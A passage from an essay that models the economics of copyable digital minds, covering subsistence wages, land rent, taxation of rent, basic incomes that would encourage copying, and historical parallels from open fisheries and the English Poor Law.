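3. With no moral or legal barrier, the only selfish reason to spare workers from slavery is that a master doesn't know how much they can do.
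4. Copying removes that uncertainty. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, measure what they achieve, and punish every other copy that falls short.
5. Owners would have little reason to relax as the economy grew, and selection for docility would make rebellion unlikely.

Hanson doesn't rule out slavery, but doubts that it would be the usual arrangement. He argues that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody uses torture to motivate them. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment as emulations or die against their will.

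The historical evidence is less settled than Hanson's summary suggests. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says that some statements in Hanson's review of the research on slavery are wrong and that others are open to dispute. Caplan's fourth step also has a weakness. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, points out that a human who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. A test on a few dozen copies is little evidence about work that changes over that long a period.

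If Caplan is right, a copy has no wage, and its owner decides how much to spend on it. The copy would be no richer than in Hanson's forecast, and its life would be worse. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and he calls his scenario a great outcome if they are not.

### Numbers, prices and chips today

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds might exist by 2050. It counts AI systems that show enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn. It leaves open whether these systems feel anything, so the totals may include some whose interests don't matter morally.

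In the first of his two methods, he estimates how many minds people would adopt for each possible use, from virtual friends to office workers. For 2050, the median total is 1.34 billion and the mean is about 12 billion. The upper figure, the sum of the 97.5th percentiles for every use, is 91 billion. The mean is far above the median because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers of digital researchers, employees or inhabitants of simulated worlds.

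Shiller's other method divides the computing power available for digital minds by the amount each one needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a second in 2050. If digital minds get 0.01 percent of that capacity, there could be about 2.3 billion minds the size of a small language model from 2023, but only about 3 million that need as much computing as a human brain. A more optimistic scenario, with a share ten times larger, gives 284 billion of the small minds.

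Neither method tests the Malthusian prediction. Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to serve human needs, and he expects demand to run out before computing power does. He mentions that some free agents, AIs that pursue their own goals, might reproduce and become very numerous, but he leaves this out of his model.

The price of AI work is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of about 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends on the task, as shown by the earlier estimates it cites of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold for two mathematics tests.

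A falling price for AI work does not mean that digital minds earn less, because companies own today's AI systems and pay them nothing. If a future digital mind had to pay its own running costs, the same trend would lower those costs as well as the price of its work, and its standard of living would depend on which fell faster.

Meanwhile, chips have become scarcer. Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year. Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that the cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent on Nvidia's B200 at 9.52 dollars an hour. AI work can get cheaper while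 chip rents rise, because better models and software get more work out of each hour on a chip.

These rents allow a rough estimate of *s*. Shiller assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within the peak capacity of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. The H100 rented for 2.74 dollars an hour in mid-October, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting one chip for a digital mind all year would therefore cost about 24,000 dollars, more than most human workers earn. Nobody knows how to run an emulation on an H100, and the brain figure is very uncertain, but at that price a digital mind could not yet undercut a low-paid human.

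A chip shortage slows copying, which helps keep up the price of each mind's work, but a mind that rents its hardware would lose that gain to higher rent.

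## If copies earn only subsistence, who gets the rest?

The rent a digital mind pays goes to whoever owns the hardware or land. On the farm with five workers, everything beyond the workers' subsistence went to the owner of the field. If humans own the hardware or land, they can be well compensated even if the copies are poor.

### One unit of land and 250,000 copies

A small numerical model gives an idea of the amounts. The numbers are illustrative and come from no published study, but the production function is a simple case of one that Korinek (2018) uses for an economy of humans and machines in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*.

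Land is the fixed factor, and there is one unit of it. If *L* copies work there, their yearly output is

*Y = √L*

so four times as many copies produce only twice as much. Running a copy costs *s* = 0.001 a year. A thousand humans own the land in equal shares and do no work. Each needs 0.1 a year as full compensation for letting the copies use it, which comes to 100 for all of them.

In a competitive market, a copy earns its marginal product, which for this function is 1/(2√*L*). With 10,000 copies, each earns 0.005, or five times its running cost. Lenders can profit by financing more copies, as in Hanson's market for contract lawyers, and they continue until the wage falls to the running cost of 0.001. At that wage √*L* is 500, so there are 250,000 copies.

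| Copies | Output | Wage per copy | Rent | Total wages above running costs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.0025 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 90,000 | 300 | 0.0017 | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| 160,000 | 400 | 0.00125 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 250,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

In the last row, the copies earn a total of 250 and spend all of it on their running costs. The landowners receive the other 250, or 0.25 each, which is two and a half times what they need. Letting the copies use the land therefore passes the compensation test, and the humans actually receive the money because they own the land. They were already fully compensated at 40,000 copies, when each copy still earned two and a half times its running cost.

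Working would hardly help humans, because a human who did the same job as a copy would earn 0.001 a year, a hundredth of the 0.1 each human needs.

### Why the surplus is largest at subsistence wages

The surplus in the last row is the largest that this land can produce. The proof takes two lines:

surplus = √*L* − *sL*

change in surplus from one more copy = 1/(2√*L*) − *s* = wage − running cost

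As long as the wage is above *s*, another copy adds more to output than it uses up, so the surplus grows. Copying stops when the wage falls to *s*. The surplus is largest at that point, because if the wage were any lower, another copy would use up more than it added.

The argument works for any production function in which each extra worker adds less than the one before, not just the square root. But it assumes that people make copies only for the work the copies do, and the result can be very different if each copy also receives a payment for existing.

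Copying raises rent by lowering the wages of existing copies. Korinek and Stiglitz prove a general version of this for an economy with constant returns to scale. One more machine worker earns exactly what it adds to output, but it also lowers the wage, and the owners of the other inputs gain exactly what the existing workers lose. With 40,000 copies on the land, for example, one more copy adds 0.0025 to output and earns 0.0025. The other copies' wages fall by 0.00125 in total, and the landowners' rent rises by the same amount.

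The largest surplus gives humans the most to live on, but the copies as a group would be better off if copying stopped much earlier. Their total wages above running costs are 60 at 40,000 copies, peak at 62.5, fall back to 60 at 90,000 copies, and then shrink to nothing as copying continues.

### Cheaper copies and a larger fund

If better hardware then halves the running cost to 0.0005, the 250,000 copies are better off at first. They still earn 0.001 each, twice what they need, and together have 125 a year left over. But this surplus makes further copying profitable, which continues until a million copies earn 0.0005 each. Output is then 1,000, wages total 500, and rent has doubled from 250 to 500. The copies have lost their gain, and each landowner receives 0.5 instead of 0.25.

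In this model, the final rent is always 1/(4*s*), where *s* is the cost of running a copy, so cheaper copies mean more money for humans. If a copy cost 0.0025 to run, copying would stop at 40,000 and rent would be exactly 100. At any higher cost, the landowners would receive less than full compensation. Falling hardware prices, which drive wages down in Hanson's growth model, also make compensation affordable here.

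### Korinek's Malthusian frontier

Korinek asks how many humans and how many machines a fixed amount of land or energy could support. He treats the two alike. Both supply labour and absorb resources, and each population grows or shrinks depending on how much its members absorb. A population stays constant when each member gets its subsistence amount, *sₕ* for a human and *sₘ* for a machine. Output is

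*Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ*

Here *T* is the fixed factor, *Lₕ* and *Lₘ* are the amounts of human and machine labour, and *Aₕ* and *Aₘ* measure their productivity. The square-root model is the case where *T* and *Aₘ* are 1, α is one half, and there are no human workers.

The Malthusian frontier is the set of efficient combinations of humans and machines that can last indefinitely. On the frontier, the two populations between them absorb all output:

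*sₕLₕ + sₘLₘ = Y*

At one end is what Korinek calls the human maximum, the largest human population that the fixed factor can support. It may include machines. If a machine produces more than it absorbs, humans can live on the difference, so adding some machines lets the same land support more people. The condition for this is

(1 − α) *Aₘ/sₘ* > *Aₕ/sₕ*

When α is one half, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a human for each unit of upkeep, because one more worker on crowded land adds only half as much as the average worker produces.

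Machines at the human maximum receive their marginal product, which just covers their subsistence. Humans receive their own marginal product and all the rent. Korinek interprets this as either humans owning everything, including the machines, or the machines being "emancipated but broke". The incomes are the same in both cases, so freeing the copies in the square-root model wouldn't by itself change what the landowners receive.

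Korinek's humans aren't rich, however, because their numbers also grow until each has only enough to subsist. If each human needed 0.1 to subsist, the rent of 250 could support 2,500 people. The thousand landowners are comfortable only because their number hasn't grown. Caplan made a similar point about crowding by other humans in *Good News About Subsistence*, a 2009 exchange with Hanson. He suggested having fewer children and putting the money saved in a trust for them, invested in land, capital or anything else that gains value as population rises. Descendants who did the same would be increasingly outnumbered, but they needn't become poor or die out.

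At the other end of the frontier, machines own the fixed factor and all output goes to maintaining machines. Korinek says such an economy would function well and would not need humans as customers. Between the two ends, humans and machines share the rent. In a later version of the talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) says the position on the frontier depends on who commands the resources, whether through property rights or by force.

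He doesn't expect humans to stay at their end automatically. If machine productivity keeps growing, he finds that the human population and the value of its labour fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

1. Humans stay at the human maximum, which he equates with machines having no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make goods for humans.
3. Machines can't do without something that only human labour provides.

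The square-root model relies on the first exception, since it simply assumes that humans keep the land.

### Rich humans and poor robots

Similarly, in Hanson's growth model, where the economy is still expanding, income per human can rise quickly even while income per machine worker falls, if humans keep a constant fraction of capital.

In his example, machines work in every job and computer prices halve every two years. If humans kept a constant share of output, income per human would double about every 19 months. After ten years it would have grown nearly 80-fold, while output per machine worker would have fallen to 1/32 of its starting level. Humans would have to reinvest enough of their income to keep their share constant.

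In Hanson's model, paying labour, computers and other capital their marginal products uses up only 77 percent of output, because their exponents add up to 0.77. Hanson leaves open who receives the other 23 percent. The obvious candidates are the owners of land and whatever other fixed inputs cause the diminishing returns.

Caplan, describing his agreement with Hanson in Econlib (2011), also traced human wealth to ownership of land, capital and huge numbers of robots. In a 2016 exchange at Econlib, Hanson said people often complained that his future didn't have humans at the centre, even when they understood that humans could "for a while own most of the em world". Caplan thought the complaint was silly, writing that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not personally assembling cars.

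The comparison works only for people who have shares. ThinkProgress pointed out that Caplan's slogan about plenty for people and subsistence for robots could just as well be plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. The square-root model supports this. A copy that owned a thousandth of the land would receive 0.25 a year, 250 times its running cost. A human with no land, capital or help from others would earn only a copy's wage, and couldn't live on it.

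### How much of the output becomes rent

Landowners receive half of the output only because of the square root. Other functions of the same type, *Y = L¹⁻ᵅ*, give land a weight of α, and rent is then a fraction α of output. If copies still cost 0.001 each and copying continues until the wage falls to that level, a small change in the weight makes a huge difference:

| Weight on land | Copies | Output | Rent |
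|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.8 million | 14,700 | 5,880 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 21,700 | 54 | 33 |

When land has a smaller weight, crowding reduces the marginal product more slowly, so copying goes on much longer. Landowners then get a smaller share of a far larger output. When the weight is 0.6, crowding stops the copying so early that rent is only 33, and the humans can't be fully compensated even though every copy is poor. Subsistence wages provably make the surplus as large as possible on the given land, but it may still be too small to compensate the humans fully.

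Land's share of output might not stay constant. Korinek and Stiglitz consider the case where labour and machines are poor substitutes for land, so the last few fields or power sources would become extremely valuable. Land's share then rises over time, and growth eventually depends on getting more out of the same land. Landowners do well, but tenants may face both lower wages and higher housing costs.

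### When nothing is fixed

If investors can multiply every input, including land or a substitute for it, the surplus contains no land rent. Korinek and Stiglitz show that such an economy can keep growing through investment, without new technology. Suppose the hardware and equipment for one copy cost 0.01 to build, and the copy produces 0.001 a year more than it costs to run. Adding copies doesn't reduce that amount, because each comes with all the inputs it needs. If copies compete for work until they earn only their running costs, whoever paid for the equipment gets the 0.001, a return of 10 percent a year.

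There is still a surplus, but humans get it by owning capital, and they have to keep investing to maintain their share. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation would probably make humans ever more unequal, with almost everything going to the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors. They argue that capital used to become less valuable when there weren't enough workers to use it, and that machines that do all the work would remove this check. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) summarises their remedy as a global progressive tax on capital, which they consider essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

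Unlike a tax on land, a tax on capital may reduce investment, because people expect to keep less of the return. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how a government might balance this effect against human needs in an extreme case where AI systems own all the capital. They compare the capital to a growing tree. Humans live on what the government harvests each year, and if it takes too much now, there will be less to harvest later. In their simplest version, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the capital a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. With faster growth and people who are less willing to postpone consumption, the figure is about 11 percent. Korinek and Lockwood give no weight to the machines' own welfare, so these rates would need rethinking for digital minds whose interests matter.

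### Owners of the software

The scarce input could also be the digital mind, if one company holds the right to copy it. In the square-root model, suppose a company owns the only mind that can do the work and charges a yearly licence fee for each copy. The most profitable fee is 0.001. A copy then has to earn 0.002 to cover the fee and its subsistence, so copying stops at 62,500 copies. The company collects 62.5 in fees, and the landowners' rent falls to 125. Together they receive 187.5, which is 62.5 less than the landowners received without the fee.

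*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar view of who might receive the surplus in the United Kingdom. In its mature automated economy, competition eliminates the return on ordinary capital such as robots, and the lasting surplus goes to the owners of AI intellectual property as licence fees, which the companies paying them can deduct from taxable profit. A robot tax therefore misses most of the surplus, and the paper recommends a levy on AI revenue instead. It also warns that if the government encouraged rival AI companies until the fees disappeared, there would be nothing left to tax, but this doesn't hold when land is scarce. In the square-root model, abolishing the licence fee raises land rent from 125 to 250, which the government can tax.

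The largest source of revenue may also change over time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that monopoly profits may be too small to compensate displaced workers when companies first adopt AI, though they can become sufficient later. Until then, governments may also have to tax the income of people who own scarce inputs to AI, such as energy, land and computing infrastructure.

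### Taxing rent for people who own nothing

So far every human has owned an equal share of the land. Suppose instead that ten of them own all of it, while the other 990 have each lost work worth 0.1 a year to the copies. The owners receive 25 each and the rest receive nothing. The arrival of the copies still passes the compensation test, because the owners could easily pay the others the 99 they lost in total, but they have no market incentive to do so.

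A tax of 40 percent on the rent would raise 100, which is enough, and would leave each owner with 15. It wouldn't reduce the number of copies or the output, because an owner who keeps 60 percent of the rent still wants the tenants who will pay the most, and nobody can reduce the amount of land or move it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, as long as governments can tax such rents without distorting behaviour, technology that replaces workers can make some people better off and nobody worse off.

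They make a similar case for taxing windfalls. If existing factories earn much more because machine labour has become cheap, taxing the unexpected gain can't discourage people from building them, since they are already built. But the government has to distinguish old factories from new ones, because taxing the new ones would discourage investment.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) extends the argument for taxing land to energy, which AI also needs and which governments can measure with existing meters. If a region's energy supply is fixed, a tax can take some of the owners' rent without reducing the total. But if people can build more power stations, an electricity tax becomes part of the cost of running a copy. A tax that added 0.001 to that cost would, like the licence fee, raise 62.5 but halve the rent, leaving 187.5 for humans instead of 250.

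Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a government might also tax other fixed factors, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets. They also show that a tax on human consumption can have much the same effect, since people eventually spend the rent they receive. In the square-root model, a 67 percent sales tax on what humans buy would take the same 40 percent of the landowners' income. The tax would have to exempt the copies' hardware and electricity, or it too would make copies more expensive to run.

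Governments today tax rent much less than the theory recommends. Korinek and Lockwood blame politics and the difficulty of telling rent apart from an ordinary return on investment. A rare earth deposit looks like a fixed factor once somebody has found it, but a heavy tax on it would discourage people from searching for more.

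## When would copying use up the surplus?

Copying uses up the surplus when each new copy is entitled to payments from a common fund. In the model with one unit of land, copying stopped at 250,000 because the next copy would have earned less than it cost to run. If a basic income covers part of that cost, the next copy is still worth making, and people will keep making copies that use more than they produce.

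### A basic income that includes copies

Shulman and Bostrom consider the common proposal to pay a tax-funded universal basic income to people who lose their work to advanced AI. They expect a fast-growing digital population to exhaust the government's revenue if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do. They call these claims insatiable because a higher payment makes more copies worth creating, which adds recipients. The government therefore can't estimate the cost as it normally would, by multiplying the payment by a fixed number of people.

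Suppose a government offers every mind 0.1 a year, which is what each human in the model needs to subsist. A copy costs only 0.001 a year to run, so the copy and whoever financed it have 0.099 to share, even if the copy never works. Cutting the payment to 0.01 still leaves them 0.009. A payment that is the same for every mind therefore has to fall well below what a human needs, towards what a copy needs, before copying slows down.

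The government could instead spend the money wherever it does the most good. Shulman and Bostrom think the money would then go to the minds that are cheapest to run, because the same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. In the model, the 0.1 that compensates one human for a year could run 100 copies. Stopping all copying might not protect humans under this rule, because existing digital minds can also use extra money to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom say a digital mind with enough hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

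*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the original paper conflates two reasons for expecting digital minds to outweigh humans: their numbers and their efficiency at turning resources into well-being. The distinction matters for a basic income. Equal payments fail because of numbers alone, and would fail even if a copy needed as many resources as a human. If payments instead go to whoever benefits most, they fail because a copy needs fewer resources for the same well-being, even if there are few copies.

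According to the critique, fairness also doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A government could likewise pay humans more because human bodies cost more to maintain. This is a good reply to the argument for equal payments, but it doesn't remove the incentive to copy, since copies have needs too. If the government promised to top up every mind's income to its subsistence cost, people could make new copies without considering whether those copies could earn a living.

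Bostrom had described a more general problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, if new humans, emulations or other AIs receive resources from a common pool when they come into existence, the population will probably grow to the limit of those resources, because the minds that tend to multiply will make up a growing share of the claimants. Bostrom expects this to happen eventually without AI, and much sooner with it.

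The population need not reach that limit if minds have to support their copies with their own money. A mind that has to share its basic income with its copies gets no more from the fund by making them, though it may still want them.

### What a small payment does to the model

The land model can show how large a payment would have to be to do damage. Suppose the government taxes the landowners' rent and gives each copy a payment *e* every year. People now make copies until the wage and the payment together just cover the running cost *s*:

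wage + *e* = *s*

The wage is still 1/(2√*L*), so the number of copies is

*L* = 1/(4(*s* − *e*)²)

With a running cost of 0.001, as before, this gives the following results. The last column is the rent minus the payments to copies.

| Payment per copy | Copies | Wage | Rent | Total payments | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 0.001 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 308,642 | 0.0009 | 278 | 31 | 247 |
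| 0.00025 | 444,444 | 0.00075 | 333 | 111 | 222 |
| 0.0004 | 694,444 | 0.0006 | 417 | 278 | 139 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

These payments increase the number of copies but don't make any copy richer. A copy that receives 0.00025 earns 0.00075 in wages, so it lives on 0.001, the same as it would without the payment.

At that payment there are 194,444 more copies than before. They add about 167 to output but cost 194 to run, so the surplus falls by 28. The government pays out 111, but landowners recover 83 of it because crowding lowers wages and raises rent. This makes a small payment surprisingly cheap. Near the point where copying would have stopped anyway, an extra copy costs only slightly more than it produces. The amount left for humans is

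(1/(4*s*)) × [1 − (*e*/(*s* − *e*))²]

and the squared term is tiny when *e* is a small part of *s*. It grows quickly after that. Humans still have the 100 they need for full compensation when the payment is 0.000436, or about 44 percent of a copy's running cost. At 50 percent they have nothing, and at any higher figure the rent can't cover the payments. A payment equal to the whole running cost removes the limit on copying entirely, because a copy could then live without working.

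Cheaper hardware makes this worse. Without a payment, halving the running cost doubled the humans' income from 250 to 500. But suppose each copy receives 0.00025, which leaves humans 222 at the old running cost. If the cost then falls to 0.0005 and the government doesn't adjust the payment, there will be four million copies, and the payments will total 1,000, which is the entire rent. Hardware prices have a long record of falling, so a payment that does little harm at first could later leave humans with nothing.

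Humans can't solve the problem by taking the same payment as the copies. If the fund divides the rent of 500 equally among a million copies and a thousand humans, each gets about 0.0005. The humans receive about 0.5 in total, but they need 100.

The result depends on new copies having a claim on the surplus. Suppose the government pays 0.0005 a year to each of the first 250,000 copies, and any copy made later has to share its original's payment. The payments total 125, which leaves 125 for humans, and each of the 250,000 copies has 0.0015 to live on, 50% more than it needs. Some may spend the extra on more copies, but this wouldn't reduce the humans' share, because later copies add nothing to the fund's costs. If the government instead offered the same payment to every copy that anyone chose to make, humans would be left with nothing and the copies would be no better off.

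### Open fisheries

Fishing grounds open to anyone lose their rent in much the same way. The economist H. Scott Gordon had studied the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, where the number of lobster traps and fishermen had grown substantially but catches had not risen for years. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called overexploitation happened because the sea's resources yield no rent.

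Someone deciding whether to take up fishing looks at what a boat catches on average. But a new boat takes some fish that other boats would have caught, so it adds less to the total catch than it brings home. People keep joining as long as the average catch covers their costs, even when another boat adds very little to the total. A private owner of the fishing ground would charge for access and stop admitting boats when the extra catch no longer covered the cost of another boat.

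The farm's 200 sacks of rent would disappear in this way if nobody owned the field and everyone who turned up got an equal share of the harvest. Even if workers after the fifth added nothing to the harvest, people would keep joining until there were fifteen, each getting a bare 20 sacks.

The last row of the copying table is the same case. A million copies produce 1,000, or 0.001 each on average, which equals their running cost. Half of each copy's 0.001 is wages and half is a share of the rent. The land still has an owner on paper, but dividing all its rent among the copies has the same effect as opening it to everyone.

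Opening a resource to everyone can still help the workers who use it. FAO's *The distributive impact of privatization* explains a 1974 result by the economist Martin Weitzman. Workers on an open resource earn the average product, while those who work for a private owner earn the lower marginal product. When an outsider takes over the resource, fewer people work there and each earns less. The former users could all gain if the new owner compensated them, but otherwise they have good reason to oppose the takeover.

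Copies have less to gain from open access than fishermen do. Weitzman assumes that employers must raise pay to attract more workers, so high earnings on the open resource attract only a limited number of newcomers. In the land model, anyone can make another copy for 0.001 a year. Copies therefore end up with 0.001 each whether humans keep the rent or the fund divides it, and open access only increases their number.

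Weitzman's finding that open access causes overuse applies to sites of average or better quality. De Meza and Gould (1985), in *Free access vs private ownership*, showed that a poor site may attract fewer workers when access is free than when an owner charges for it. A basic income would increase crowding on poor sites as well as good ones, because copies would receive it wherever they worked and so would need lower wages.

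Shared ownership alone doesn't destroy rent. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, reviewed evidence from the two decades after the biologist Garrett Hardin predicted that people would eventually overexploit any resource they used in common. They found a surprising number of cases in which users had excluded outsiders and agreed on rules for sustainable use. Karpoff (2021) likewise attributes overuse to rights of use that exclude nobody, whereas Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and favoured coercive remedies. Humans and digital minds could therefore share a fund safely if making a copy didn't create a new member.

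### Did the Poor Law create more poor people?

Malthus made a similar argument about English poor relief, which he thought helped create the poor it supported. Under the Old Poor Law, each parish taxed its residents to support its poor. By the early nineteenth century, many parishes also paid child allowances to working labourers with large families. Malthus thought labourers had no reason to delay marriage if the parish would provide for their children, and that the extra children would eventually push wages down. A royal commission repeated the argument in 1834, complaining that a labourer on bare subsistence pay "has only to marry, and it increases".

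*Malthus Was Right After All* (Boyer 1989) calculates what the allowances were worth. A parish typically paid 1.5 shillings a week for each eligible child. Over a year, this came to about 14 percent of a farm labourer's earnings of £28. If the parish began payments with the third child under ten, a family with births two and a half years apart would receive the third child's allowance for five years. At a 5 percent interest rate, that allowance was worth £17.70 at the child's birth, or 63 percent of a year's earnings. If payments began with the fourth child, that child's allowance was worth 34 percent of a year's earnings.

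Boyer then compared birth rates from 1826 to 1830 across 214 parishes in twelve counties of south-eastern England, allowing for differences in wages, housing, population density, infant deaths, plots of land for labourers and home-based industry. Birth rates were 25 percent higher in parishes that began allowances at three children than in parishes without allowances, and 17 percent higher in those that began at four. Birth rates were also higher where wages were higher, which fits Malthus's theory.

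The effect was just as large, 17 percent, in parishes that paid nothing until the fifth child, although few families could have collected much there. Boyer found this surprising and suggested that those parishes might have paid for older children or that parents had spaced births more closely. A simpler version of the regression gives a smaller effect, about 13 percent for allowances from the third child. Boyer preferred the larger figure because errors in counting births distort the simpler calculation.

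Boyer found no sign that parishes had adopted allowances because their birth rates were high. He tested for this by predicting each parish's allowance policy partly from its distance from London and its share of farm workers. The test falls short of proof, particularly since distance from London turned out to be a poor predictor. The records also lacked people's ages, so he had to count births per hundred families and couldn't check whether some parishes simply had more young wives.

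The historian James Huzel had reached the opposite conclusion in 1980 from the same census records. He used three comparisons, which Boyer describes:

- In 22 parishes that had abolished allowances, births and marriages mostly rose afterwards, and infant mortality mostly fell.
- Huzel compared 11 parishes in Kent that paid both child allowances and wage supplements with 18 that paid neither.
- He also divided 49 Kent parishes into five groups according to their child allowance policies.

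None of these showed that allowances raised birth rates, and Huzel suggested reversing Malthus's hypothesis. Boyer objects that the Kent comparisons don't account for anything else that affects births. He also thinks parishes may have abolished allowances because wages had risen or food had become cheaper, either of which would have encouraged people to marry and have children.

Later research has mostly gone against Malthus. Wrigley and Smith (2019), in *Malthus and the Poor Law*, used the 1851 census, which recorded age, sex and marital status together, to compare marriage patterns across counties. They compared farming counties that had widely used the relief system adopted by magistrates at Speenhamland in 1795 with other places, and concluded that Malthus was mistaken. However, the census came 17 years after Parliament cut relief, and we can't tell from marriage patterns whether allowances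 led married couples to have more children. Clark and Page, in *Welfare reform, 1834*, used the large differences in local relief rules before the reform and found no evidence of any of the social harms that the reform's supporters had blamed on relief.

Boyer's study is a better test of birth rates than Huzel's comparisons because he allowed for other causes. But it covers only one set of parishes over five years, and the later evidence makes it hard to be confident that the effect was as large as 25 percent.

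### From births to copies

Even if Boyer is right, English labourers are a poor guide to how quickly a digital population would respond. People limited births mainly by marrying late or not at all, according to *The Preventive Check in Medieval and Pre-Industrial England*. An allowance could lead a couple to marry sooner, but any effect on the number of workers came many years later, and Parliament didn't cut relief until 39 years after the Speenhamland decision. With hardware available, a copy can start work within minutes. If the number of copies doubled every month, as the economy does in *The Age of Em*, it would grow from 250,000 to a million in two months, and a government that reviewed its basic income once a year would respond too late.

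Investors who make copies for profit also have different motives from parents. For a couple deciding whether to have another child, an extra 1.5 shillings a week was one consideration among many, and couples could have only so many children. An investor can respond to any payment that covers the gap between a copy's wages and its running costs, and can keep making more copies. So investors might respond strongly even if Huzel or Wrigley and Smith are right that labourers hardly responded. Even if Boyer is right, his 25 percent can't serve as an estimate for copies.

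The strongest reason to expect a slower response is that a shortage of chips could hold back copying, much as a shortage of cottages held back births in another of Malthus's arguments. He thought poor relief raised birth rates less than one might expect because couples had nowhere to live. Boyer found some support for this in birth rates, which were 2.8 percent lower where there were 10 percent more families per house. But until factories made enough chips, much of each payment would go to the chips' owners as higher rent.

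## Does it matter whether humans are paid before or after the copying?

Digital minds who pay for their own copies put no strain on a basic income, but they may be spending money they owe to humans. Once they have spent it all on copies, they can repay humans only by shutting some copies down.

Suppose 1,000 digital minds each earn 1 a year and cost 1 a year to run. If they take over a resource from humans, such as a hydroelectric dam, their total income rises from 1,000 to 3,000 a year and the humans lose 1,200 a year. The transfer passes the compensation test because the digital minds gain 2,000 a year and could repay the humans in full with 800 left over.

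Instead of repaying the humans, they make copies. For simplicity, suppose the copies add nothing to the total income of 3,000.

| Digital minds | Income per mind | Left after running costs | Minds to shut down for full repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 1.67 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 1.25 | 600 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,200 |

With 3,000 minds, each has an income of 1 again and nothing to spare. Repaying the humans 1,200 would leave 1,800, enough to run only 1,800 minds. Giving back the dam would be even worse, because the minds' total income would fall to 1,000 and 2,000 of them would have to shut down. It would also fail the compensation test, since the digital minds would lose 2,000 and the humans would gain only 1,200.

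The digital minds benefited from the dam in the form of 2,000 additional lives. Hanson argues that uploads who copy themselves must prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents accept the expense of children. Even if he's right, the minds can't use those additional lives to compensate humans. The result of the compensation test therefore depends on when it is applied. If the population doubles every month, it passes 1,800 in less than four weeks and reaches 3,000 in about seven. A transfer that passed the test on 1 January could be impossible to compensate for by late February.

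Copies that earned their full running costs, like those in the square-root model, would not cause this problem. If each extra copy in the dam example earned half its running cost, the population would reach 5,000 before the money ran out, and full repayment would require shutting down 2,400 minds. Hanson expects minds who make unprofitable copies to fall behind in the long run, but that wouldn't help humans who need the money this year.

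Waiting to pay humans can even be worthwhile if digital minds invest the money. In the model that Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a tree, AI systems spend part of their resources on their own goals, and the government can't tax this part. An AI that values spending next year at 96 percent of spending now uses up 4 percent of its resources this way each year, while one that values it at 50 percent uses up half. In the extreme case, digital minds spend everything on copies, and waiting gains humans nothing.

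### A charge on the resource

The humans could instead hand over the dam subject to a prior charge, which requires whoever owns it to pay them the first 1,200 of its income every year. The digital minds then have 1,800 to live on, so copying stops at 1,800 minds and the humans lose nothing.

Late repayment also ends with 1,800 minds and 1,200 for the humans, but only after 1,200 minds have shut down. With the charge, nobody creates those minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss whether to create digital minds separately from what to do once they exist. Some people think morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. They would see no loss in never making a copy, but they would have to give some weight to the interests of a copy that already exists.

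Timing matters even when humans ask for very little. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They think humans might find this at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich. Before the copying, both sides have reason to accept the compromise because it lowers their risk of getting nothing. But if a billion digital minds were already using all the resources to stay alive, collecting 0.01 percent would mean shutting down about 100,000 of them.

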